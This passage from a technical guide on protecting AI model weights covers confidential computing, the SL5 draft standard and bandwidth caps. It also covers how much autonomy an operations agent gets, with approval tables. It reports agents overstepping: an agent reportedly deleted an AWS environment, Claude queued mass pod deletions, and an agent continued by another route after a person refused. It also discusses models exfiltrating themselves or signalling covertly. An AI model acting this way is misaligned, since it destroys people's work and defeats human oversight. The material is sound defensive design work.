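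Asad and colleagues exclude software bugs and distillation from C8s' security guarantees. A trusted execution environment also can't keep a service running if the operator cuts the power. The developer still has to review its code, limit queries at the gateway and keep a second copy of the service elsewhere.

### What changes when the model moves to another chip

NVIDIA's procedure doesn't work for other accelerators because each manufacturer has its own signing keys, measurements and reference values. A report from the CPU alone isn't enough either, because a confidential virtual machine treats attached devices as untrusted until they are verified. The table lists what the developer can start from on four platforms and what it should ask for before sending any weights.

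| Platform | Starting point | What to ask the provider |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU | Does this model encrypt traffic between GPUs? Hopper's eight-GPU mode doesn't; Blackwell's does |
| AMD GPUs | AMD's SEV-SNP attests the virtual machine on the CPU | Does the GPU sign a report of its own, and who publishes the reference values? |
| Google TPUs | Google Cloud advertises confidential inference on the TPU 8tx | Does the report cover the TPU or only the AMD processor beside it? Do other TPU models have the same protection? |
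| AWS Trainium | Assume no attestation of the chip until AWS supplies a sample report | Does the chip sign the report, or does the host sign on its behalf? |

The AMD row is easy to misread. AMD makes both CPUs and GPUs, so a provider can truthfully advertise AMD confidential computing while protecting only the CPU. NVIDIA GPUs also often run beside AMD CPUs, and in those systems the same SEV-SNP report is half of the evidence.

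When the example's model moves from the training cloud to a different cloud for serving, a valid report about a training server is not evidence about a serving server. The developer has to write new rules for its verifier, find a new source of revocation notices and measure the cost again. If the new platform has no equivalent to NVIDIA's GPU report, the developer also can no longer confirm that the weights will stay encrypted outside the accelerator.

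The developer can sign a hash of the weights when training ends, and the serving software can check it before loading the model. Moving to a different chip often means converting the weights to another format, which changes the hash. The developer should do the conversion on a machine it controls, then sign the new file together with a record of the original hash and the conversion software.

If the serving cloud can't attest its accelerators, the developer has three realistic choices. It can rent NVIDIA GPUs from the second cloud and give up the advantages of a different chip. It can accept that the cloud's administrators may be able to read the weights, and rely on the contract, access logs and physical controls. Or it can use the unattested accelerators only for models whose theft it could tolerate. The second choice may be acceptable for the released model at SL3 if the cloud can show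 strong controls on its own staff.

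## Protecting model weights against a state attacker

Confidential computing and whole-server rental can protect a released model from criminals and curious administrators. But a model whose theft would be catastrophic needs a design that still works after a state has bribed an employee, taken over a server or opened up a chip. Thiergart and colleagues describe such a design in version 0.1 of their SL5 draft standard (March 2026). The draft is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of controls, so it lists only what a company would have to add or change. It is meant mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best models are worth more in internal use than they would earn from customers.

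### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still span several cities, with offices and data centres joined by encrypted links. Each link runs through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are inside this network and are the only places where systems may access a protected model's weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's inner workings happen there. Each enclave is at a single site and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Its machines run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers elsewhere on the SL5 network use the model through a controlled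 interface.

Data from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors look for poisoned training data, malicious code and jailbreak attempts (inputs meant to make a model ignore its safeguards). People review what the detectors flag, or at least a sample of it. Staff record which version of a detector checked each dataset, so they can scan old data again when the detectors improve.

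Applying the signed-code rule everywhere would make automated research unworkable, because an AI researcher writes and runs new code all day and people can't review every script. Thiergart and colleagues therefore keep AI models' experiments outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges in the wider SL5 network. The protected model stays in its enclave and sends out either code or a high-level plan that a less capable model outside turns into code.

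These experiments run on machines with no direct access to the protected weights and no route to the internet, which limits the harm if one goes wrong. However, some valuable experiments don't fit this arrangement. Fine-tuning the protected model, for example, requires the weights, so the code must be tested and signed first. To estimate the slowdown, a laboratory would need to know how much of its research falls into this group.

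### Shielded rooms

All equipment on the SL5 network is kept in "Red Zones", rooms built to a subset of the US rules for facilities that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two sets of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorised person in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

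Electronics give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. Shielding around the room blocks these signals, but racks that hold protected models also need their own shielding, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. This would also make it harder for an advanced model to communicate covertly by varying its hardware's emissions, a possibility the draft mentions. Cables carrying enclave traffic out of a Red Zone have to run through hardened or alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the usual rule for US intelligence facilities.

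A laboratory that is worried only about the theft of weights and keys can apply fewer of these rules than one that is also worried about sabotage or the theft of research ideas. The company's own security chief or site manager certifies the rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

### Accelerators that shut out the host

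NVIDIA's current GPU protection depends on a trusted environment in the server's CPU, which attackers with physical access have broken. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Such a chip holds its own identity key, accepts only signed code, blocks the server from accessing its memory and encrypts traffic to other accelerators. It also detects tampering and may erase its secrets in response.

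Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built a prototype of this kind on Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator by changing its firmware and drivers but not its hardware. A job runs in five steps:

1. The accelerator proves which firmware it is running and sets up encrypted channels with the model's owner and the user.
2. The server copies the encrypted model and data into the accelerator's memory without being able to read them.
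3. The accelerator removes the server's access to that memory, and only then decrypts the contents.
4. Before the model starts, the accelerator checks the program for each operation and the sequence of tasks.
5. The accelerator encrypts the results before it restores the server's access to that part of memory.

The fourth step addresses what the SL5 draft calls a composition attack, in which a hostile server strings together approved operations to get data out, for example by adding an ordinary copy command to the job. A signature check on each operation would not catch this, because every operation is genuine. The draft also suggests combining many operations into larger programs that reviewers have verified cannot leak data. A laboratory could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the laboratory's own software.

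Ascend-CC slowed a 125-million-parameter model by 0.91% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.028% with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. These figures are weak evidence of the slowdown for a leading model. Dhar and colleagues used an accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for a 70-billion-parameter model, and a large training run also has to protect traffic among thousands of chips. They also exclude side channels, which a state attacker would try. A laboratory that uses other chips would need its own supplier to build in equivalent functions.

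### Five tiers of staff and the two-person rule

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job brings someone to the weights and the systems that protect them. Staff at every level complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use.

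| Level | Vetting | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Baseline checks at SenL-1, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than at SenL-2 | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and their referees | Give notice of travel; acknowledge the two-person rule |
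| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | The same kinds of interview, with checks repeated every 13 months | Follow special procedures; accept restrictions after leaving |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The company also lists the operations that need two people's approval, chiefly those involving protected weights or their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce two-person approval by splitting a key between two people, so that neither can decrypt the weights alone.

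The two-person rule partly makes up for the weakness of private vetting, because a state would have to recruit or deceive two employees rather than one. In its notes on the control, NIST advises rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and considering the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response.

### Working out the bandwidth limit

The last barrier is a hardware-enforced cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. An intruder who controls all the enclave's software still can't raise it. In section 3.9 of the draft, Thiergart and colleagues reason that a protected model is much larger than the answers people need from it, so a slow link can carry the answers while making the weights take impractically long to steal, even if nobody notices the intruder. They add that a laboratory needs other controls if its outputs are not much smaller than its model.

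The draft sets no number. Each laboratory is supposed to choose a limit to suit its model's size and its likely attackers, and the appendix lists specific thresholds as an open question. The basic calculation is to divide the size of the weights in bits by the speed of the link. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which gives the times in the second column:

| Outgoing limit | One terabyte | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
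|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |

The other columns matter because a thief can compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 16-fold to 100-fold compression is possible with little loss if the thief spends computing time restoring the model afterwards. The 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The higher estimates are less certain because they rest largely on how closely compressed weights matched the originals. A designer who plans for 100-fold compression would need a limit of 10 kbit/s, not 1 Mbit/s, to make the theft last 93 days.

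Slowing a theft also gives the defenders more time to notice it. In Brown and colleagues' model, if the chance of detection each day is *p*, the chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If monitoring has a 1% chance of catching the intruder each day, a 93-day theft succeeds about 39% of the time and a 5.8-day theft about 94%. Even a strict limit can therefore leave the defenders with poor odds if monitoring is weak.

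#### Why the limit rules out some training

Some companies train one model across several sites, which have to exchange updates regularly. A site that sends one terabyte a day needs an average outbound bandwidth of about 93 Mbit/s, and an intruder who can use that link could send out one terabyte of weights in a day. A bandwidth limit low enough to stop the theft would therefore also stop this kind of training.

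The draft requires anything too large for the limit to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. A courier who carries one terabyte a day moves as much data as the 93 Mbit/s link, but people can guard and account for each disk. Thiergart and colleagues speculate, for example, that sites could train a model by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the results of its own attempts, and exchange updates by disk once a day. Methods that need an exchange every few seconds would have to stay within one site.

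#### How much work fits through

Text needs very little bandwidth. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) count an uncompressed token as at most about 16.6 bits, so a 1 Mbit/s link can carry roughly 60,000 tokens a second. They used small language models adapted to different subjects to compress chatbot text to about a tenth of that size with no loss, which would raise the figure to about 600,000. A 10 kbit/s link would carry about 600 tokens a second uncompressed or 6,000 compressed, which could be barely enough for a laboratory running many AI researchers at once. The SL5 draft suggests saving bandwidth by stripping out the model's reasoning, combining results inside the enclave and keeping systems that need a lot of data inside it.

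Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much narrower channel, in which a small model outside an enclave would ask a large model inside it ten yes-or-no questions. They used problems that the small model had failed to solve but a stronger model had solved. With the ten answers, the small model solved 23 to 72% of these problems on easier tests and about 7 to 38% on harder ones.

Most of that gain remained when the small model answered its own questions. The large model's answers added at most about nine percentage points on any test, and it was given the correct solutions, which it would not have in real use. Compressing ordinary answers is more practical for now.

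A bandwidth limit cannot protect small secrets, such as an encryption key or a research idea that may fit on one page. RAND expects that companies could need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication to reach its two highest levels of protection for research ideas. An intruder can also hide pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checks on a model's outputs that aim to make such theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. These checks complement a bandwidth limit by reducing the share of permitted traffic that a thief can use.

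### Gaps in the draft

Thiergart and colleagues single out three unanswered questions. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to withstand a state, or whether the government has to help. Thiergart and colleagues updated the web edition of the standard on 4 June 2026, though it is still version 0.1, with 43 controls. Its revised page on vetting, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, now gives two routes. A company can partner with the government and rely on official investigations, which offers the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Or it can use the SenL tiers without the government taking part, although they would work much better if the government shared information.

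The screening of incoming data is harder to fix. The draft requires detectors but acknowledges that the best available ones are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. A state could therefore get poisoned data through the staging area, and the air gap wouldn't stop it because staff would carry the data across themselves. Human reviewers would catch only some of it, because they mainly see what the detectors have flagged.

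It is still unclear whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. If none can, the rule on physical media would probably restrict or prevent training across several sites, according to the paper. The paper asks for evidence on the security of such links and for ways to train under the rule.

By design, the draft also covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. The full standard will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which applies to cloud systems that hold secret information. A laboratory that met all 43 controls in the draft would still have much to do to reach SL5.

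This version has no measures specific to misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend), but some of its rules still help against them. The bandwidth limit would constrain a model trying to copy itself out, just as it would a human thief. It would not stop a model from falsifying research results or writing flawed security code, because those outputs would be small, look normal and leave through an approved channel.

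### Whether to prepare now

The Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months. To do that, a laboratory has to commit to chips and buildings well ahead. The draft has no cost estimate, so a laboratory can't tell what keeping this option open would cost.

The date may also be too late. The draft cites OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously. If they are right, laboratories will need SL5 before or just as it becomes available. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not exist before AI research is automated. Laboratories therefore have reason to start the slowest work first and to plan how to limit what they train if the protection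 isn't ready.

#### Research speed and a narrower design

Security engineers Comer and Young (2026) conclude in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". They instead started from the losses an AI data centre must prevent and removed every feature it could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. Its users have to accept delays and interruptions.

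RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar design for running finished models. The design uses data diodes (hardware that lets data flow in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that the rules for passing data between its parts work as intended. RAND says such centres can be built today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that their limits make them unsuitable for general use.

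A data centre with fixed software can't serve the Task Force's main intended users, researchers who change their code every day. The narrower design therefore suits a government that wants to run a sensitive model better than a laboratory that wants to improve one. Its simplicity is still a useful test for the SL5 draft, because every service a laboratory adds to an enclave for convenience is one more thing it has to defend. Existing software is a large part of the problem, since leading laboratories can have up to billions of lines of code, according to IFP, a US think tank.

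#### Dependence on government

Government help is the part of the plan a laboratory can least prepare on its own. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the US president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships can include help with vetting staff.

That help could come with conditions. Just Security also cites a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US laboratories from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. A laboratory with many foreign researchers might lose more from such a ban than it gained from better vetting. The SL5 draft has not settled how to screen non-US citizens, and it questions whether its monitoring is feasible under the laws of states such as California and Illinois.

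Public funding is the usual answer to the objection about cost. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships between government and industry sixth in importance, partly because these could pay for measures that no single company can justify commercially. They ranked tamper-resistant hardware for holding weights eighth. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. Each recommended action is meant to be worth doing even if the others never happen, which makes the proposal easier to defend than one that is useful only once every part is in place.

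#### How laboratories have responded

Laboratories have helped with the draft but have not publicly adopted it. Its acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading laboratories. The results could provide figures on cost and lost research time, which are missing from the debate.

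Anthropic expects that it may one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. In April 2026, it reported that it had begun two "moonshot" security research projects. It also aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic has redacted parts of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to compare the work with the SL5 draft.

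### What the example's developer can use

As it stands, the example deployment can't meet the draft because its gateway accepts requests from the internet and its weights travel between clouds over a network. The developer can still adopt some of the draft's measures at SL3 or SL4.

The most useful defense is a hardware limit on traffic leaving the training cluster. Day-to-day work there sends out little besides logs and results, so the limit can be low. When a model is ready for release, two people can approve a temporary exception for the transfer server or send an encrypted disk to the serving cloud. At 10 Gbit/s, transferring one terabyte requires an exception of only about 15 minutes.

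A limit on outbound traffic gives less protection in the serving cloud, because it has to permit much heavier traffic there. A service that produces one million tokens a second needs about 17 Mbit/s for uncompressed text. An attacker with that much bandwidth could copy out one terabyte of weights in under six days, so the developer would have to rely more on monitoring.

Before signing a long lease, the developer can also ask the training cloud provider whether shielded rooms could be added to the building later, and whether its next accelerators will protect their memory without relying on the CPU. Signed code is easier to introduce. The developer can start with the servers that hold checkpoints, where the software changes less often than researchers' own code.

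## Deciding what agents may do alone and what people must approve

Bandwidth limits and signed code restrict everyone who works in the training cluster, including agents. Within those limits, the developer has to decide which actions its operations agent may take without asking. It should allow enough that failed jobs don't have to wait until someone wakes up, but not so much that the agent can delete weeks of work in seconds. An outage at AWS illustrates the danger, although Amazon disputes that an agent caused it.

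### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. According to GeekWire's summary of the story, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

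Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling AI's involvement a "coincidence". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted anything.

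The two explanations call for different fixes. If Amazon is right, the developer should tighten access control by applying least privilege to the agent and the engineers who use it. Amazon has added mandatory peer review for production access. If the newspaper's sources are right, a correctly configured role may not be enough, because an agent with legitimate permission to repair a system can choose a destructive repair. Deletion then has to be a separate permission reserved for people, even when the agent is working through an engineer's account.

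A developer can adopt both fixes without settling the dispute. Even by Amazon's account, Kiro's default of asking first did not prevent the outage, so the developer should send an agent's requests to take destructive actions to someone other than the engineer who started it.

In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about several more outages. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but no longer did by the time of the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have. That explanation is also a reason to limit how much any single action can affect.

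### Sorting the agent's actions

Four questions are enough to sort most of an agent's actions:

1. Can someone undo it, and how quickly? Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".
2. How much can it affect? The answer should count servers, lost work and other people's jobs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.
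3. How fast must it happen? Some actions are useless if the agent has to wait for a person.
4. Does it change the safeguards themselves, such as logging, access rules or the agent's own limits?

The developer applies the answer to the fourth question first. People must make any change to the safeguards, even if it looks small or reversible. Ghanem also says people must decide whether to accept a remaining risk and whether to replace a model used in any security role.

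A person approves each action that is hard to undo or could do serious harm. The agent may act alone when an action is reversible and has limited reach, but it must stay within bounds that an accountable person has set, and people check a sample of these actions afterwards. If an action can't be undone and can't wait for approval, the agent is not given the ability to take it.

Ghanem also asks whether an independent test can confirm that the action was right, and whether an attacker could influence the information behind it. The answers can make a decision stricter or looser. The second question matters for the operations agent, because anyone who can run a job can write to that job's log.

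Whether an action can be undone is easy to misjudge. In a worked example from *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), an operations agent notices slow network traffic and proposes a new firewall rule to get around a blocked gateway. Deleting the rule later takes seconds, but it doesn't remove an intruder who got in while the rule was in effect. The paper's design sends the request to a person if the rule would admit traffic from the whole internet.

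*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns the first two questions into a score:

rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is how much the action would affect, *B*max is the largest effect of any action considered in the same incident, and *r* is how easily people can undo that type of action, from 0 to 1. The paper sets *r* at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart, based on 30 hand-labelled recoveries. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically. A configuration rollback therefore always runs automatically, but a restart does so only if *B* is at most 44% of *B*max.

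The formula's weakness is that it scores each action relative to the alternatives. Suppose the agent can restart either 60 servers or 20, and the effect is proportional to the number of servers. Restarting 20 scores 0.70 and goes ahead. If 20 had been the largest option, it would have scored 0.10 and gone to a person. The developer should add a fixed limit on how many servers the agent can restart without approval.

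Training also needs separate rules for restarting failed jobs and healthy ones, rather than a single score for all restarts. Restarting a failed job loses nothing more, because the work since its last checkpoint is already gone. Restarting a healthy job discards the work since its last checkpoint, which in Upstage's run could have been more than two hours on 480 GPUs.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system whose agent must write a script to undo each action it proposes. The agent can take reversible steps on its own, such as ending a login session, but a person must authorise irreversible ones, such as wiping data. The developer could require the same of its operations agent, provided someone tests the scripts before an emergency.

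### Five levels of autonomy

After sorting the actions, people can use a scale to describe how much freedom the agent has with each one. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels for the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The last column applies these levels to the example.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | In the training cluster |
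|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Read the logs and carry out every response | An engineer finds the fault and restarts the job |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision | The agent suggests a cause and the engineer restarts the job |
| 2 | Prepares a response and waits | Approve critical actions | The agent prepares the restart and the engineer confirms it |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks | Supervise and handle exceptions | The agent restarts failed jobs and calls an engineer if they keep failing |
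| 4 | Runs whole functions | Set policy and audit the results | The agent manages all recovery and engineers check the records later |

These numbers don't match CoSAI's scale, which puts an agent that restarts jobs overnight at Level 4 rather than Level 3. A contract should therefore name the scale it uses. An agent can also work at different levels for different actions.

Mohsin and colleagues suggest raising an agent's autonomy as people come to trust it. Their formula is *A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*), where *A* is autonomy, *C* the task's complexity, *R* its risk and *T* trust, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust depends on the AI's record, its uncertainty and how well it explains itself. But high trust cancels out risk in this formula. With both weights at 0.5, a task with complexity 0.5 and risk 0.9 gets an autonomy of 0.93 if trust is 0.9, which puts it at Level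 4. A developer shouldn't use the formula for deletions, because one mistake can destroy the only copy, however good the agent's record is.

The researchers tried out the framework by putting CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models, into security exercises on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. Attackers tried to falsify depth readings, disrupt a conveyor belt and derail an autonomous train. CyberAlly started at Level 1, worked mainly at Level 2 and reached Level 3 for some low-risk tasks. The share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes.

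The results suggest that an assistant that asks before major actions can still save a lot of time. They provide less support for the five levels, because the exercises didn't compare the same work at different levels. CyberAlly had also trained on data from earlier exercises in the same series, so it may do less well in an unfamiliar network. It sometimes imposed blocks by mistake, which analysts had to reverse, but blocks are easy to lift.

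Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft is stricter about critical actions. It calls for a technical mechanism that requires a person's final approval for actions such as promoting a model to production. On the five-level scale, critical actions would stay at Level 2 or below however well the agent had performed. The draft doesn't define "critical", but operators can use the four questions to decide which actions qualify. For example, they can replace the wrong model in minutes, but by then it may have answered thousands of users.

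### How many requests people can handle

Suppose a developer's agents take 50,000 actions a day, counting each command as an action. If 1% need approval and each review takes three minutes, the reviews will take 25 person-hours a day.

| Share needing approval | Requests a day | Review time | People needed (eight-hour shifts) | Time per request with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 25 hours | About 3 | 58 seconds |
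| 5% | 2,500 | 125 hours | About 16 | 12 seconds |
| 10% | 5,000 | 250 hours | About 31 | 6 seconds |

Covering weekends as well would take more than four full-time employees at 1% and about 22 at 5%. The 10% row is plausible. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an early system at Nuro, a self-driving company, that approved about 90% of a coding agent's actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. Coding differs from cluster repair, so the developer should measure its own share.

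A company that can't hire that many reviewers will get rushed approvals unless it reduces the number it asks for. The best way to do that is to have people approve decisions instead of commands. Diagnosing and restarting a job may take dozens of commands but is one decision. At the failure rate Salpekar and colleagues reported for a Meta job, a cluster of 1,000 servers has 2.3 interruptions a day, so reviewing every restart would take about seven minutes a day.

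If a restart needs approval and the on-call engineer takes half an hour to answer at night, a stopped 480-GPU job wastes 240 GPU-hours. That is a good reason to let the agent restart failed jobs alone, but it doesn't apply to actions that can wait until morning.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists other ways to reduce the number of approval requests. Some systems bundle related actions into one request. Others let the agent work freely inside an isolated workspace, called a sandbox, and require approval only when an action would reach outside it.

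A second AI model can also screen the actions. When Anthropic ran its automated check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 50,000 actions a day would produce about 200 false alarms, which would take a person ten hours to review. When the check blocks an action, Anthropic's product normally tells the agent to find a safer way, and it calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

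### How well people review requests

The largest study comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

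Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers weren't risking projects of their own. The check also did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 cases in Anthropic's earlier work in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't work, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the study would still have got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and the operations agent makes many such changes.

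Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got better results from people with no software background, who supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones and took about eight seconds over each decision. The requests were few, in plain language and often improper, so participants had less chance to form a habit of approving. Real operations requests are more numerous and seldom improper, so Anthropic's result is probably the better guide to a busy approval queue.

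Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. They could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about unwanted actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Anyone filling in an approval table will also be tempted to write "ask" in every doubtful row, but this only postpones the decision until someone has less time to think.

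Badly written approval requests also cause trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to the on-call engineer should therefore state the job, its owner, how much work would be lost, and how to undo the action.

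People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are at least reading them. The operations agent could submit one repair plan for approval and then carry out its steps.

When a person refuses an agent's command, the refusal also has to cover other ways of getting the same result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

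That warning applies to any scheme in which an agent earns autonomy by collecting approvals. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes one that requires an unbroken run of approvals for each type of action, so every rejection resets the count. On its assumptions, the agent would need an average of 202 approvals before it could write documentation alone, and 965 before it could change business logic. At 2.3 interruptions a day, 965 approvals would take almost 14 months. If reviewers approve by habit, the run reflects that habit more than the agent's reliability.

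### An approval table for the operations agent

The developer can now fill in the table for the example. The levels come from Mohsin and colleagues, and the numerical limits are starting points for the infrastructure team to adjust.

| Action | Who decides | Level | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read job logs and hardware alerts | Agent | 4 | No power to change or delete them |
| Requeue a failed job | Agent | 3 | Two attempts, then call an engineer |
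| Requeue it without a suspect server | Agent | 3 | Only while spare servers remain |
| Power-cycle an idle server | Agent | 3 | One at a time, unless tampering is suspected |
| Stop or restart a healthy job | On-call engineer | 2 | Request states the owner and the work at risk |
| Return a server for replacement | On-call engineer, or security team if tampering is suspected | 2 | Save evidence first |
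| Change a job's code or settings | Job's owner | 2 | Request shows the exact change |
| Open a network connection | Security team | 1 | Agent may only recommend it |
| Delete a checkpoint | Job's owner | 1 | Agent has no access to the storage |
| Copy weights out or release a model | Two authorised people | 0 | Agent takes no part |
| Change the agent's permissions, limits or logging | Security team | 0 | Agent takes no part |
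| Give keys to a server that failed attestation | Nobody | None | The server must pass first |

The table gives the agent several small permissions instead of one broad one. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of operations agents, predicts that the field will also develop toward many narrow grants of authority rather than one "universal operator".

A good test for each Level 3 row is to ask what a hijacked agent could do with it. An attacker who controlled the operations agent through a poisoned log could waste two restarts of a failed job or switch off an idle server, but couldn't stop a healthy job or delete a checkpoint. The attacker could still repeat the attack on many jobs, so the team also needs an hourly limit across the cluster.

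Agents can cause damage on that scale without an attacker. Anthropic reports that in one long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Under the table's rules, an engineer would have received those commands as one request to stop healthy jobs, with the number of GPUs stated. These rules only work if software outside the agent enforces them.

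### When the approver can't judge the request

Critics of human approval object that a person who can't judge a request only takes the blame. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. may see a diagnosis based on thousands of log lines and have no practical way to check it. If the engineer clicks "approve" and the job is lost, the decision is recorded as a human's. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error".

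Ghanem largely accepts this objection. He thinks a company shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard if that person lacks the skill, information or time to judge. He proposes planting faulty requests to see how many of them reviewers catch. He would also compare how often reviewers overrule the agent with how often it is wrong, because reviewers who never overrule an agent that makes mistakes aren't really reviewing its requests. He also wants reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, so that they don't adopt its errors. That would probably push the average review past three minutes, which is another reason to keep the list short. Ghanem hasn't tested the framework as a whole.

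If the on-call engineers miss most of the planted faults, the developer should give them better information, move the action to Level 1 or add an automated check. A check that uses the same AI model as the agent may miss the same mistakes the agent does. Ghanem would measure this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted independently. If it misses 40% of the first and 10% of the second, the ratio is 4, and the checker's general score greatly overstates its usefulness. A fixed rule, such as confirming that a job belongs to the person who asked to stop it, doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

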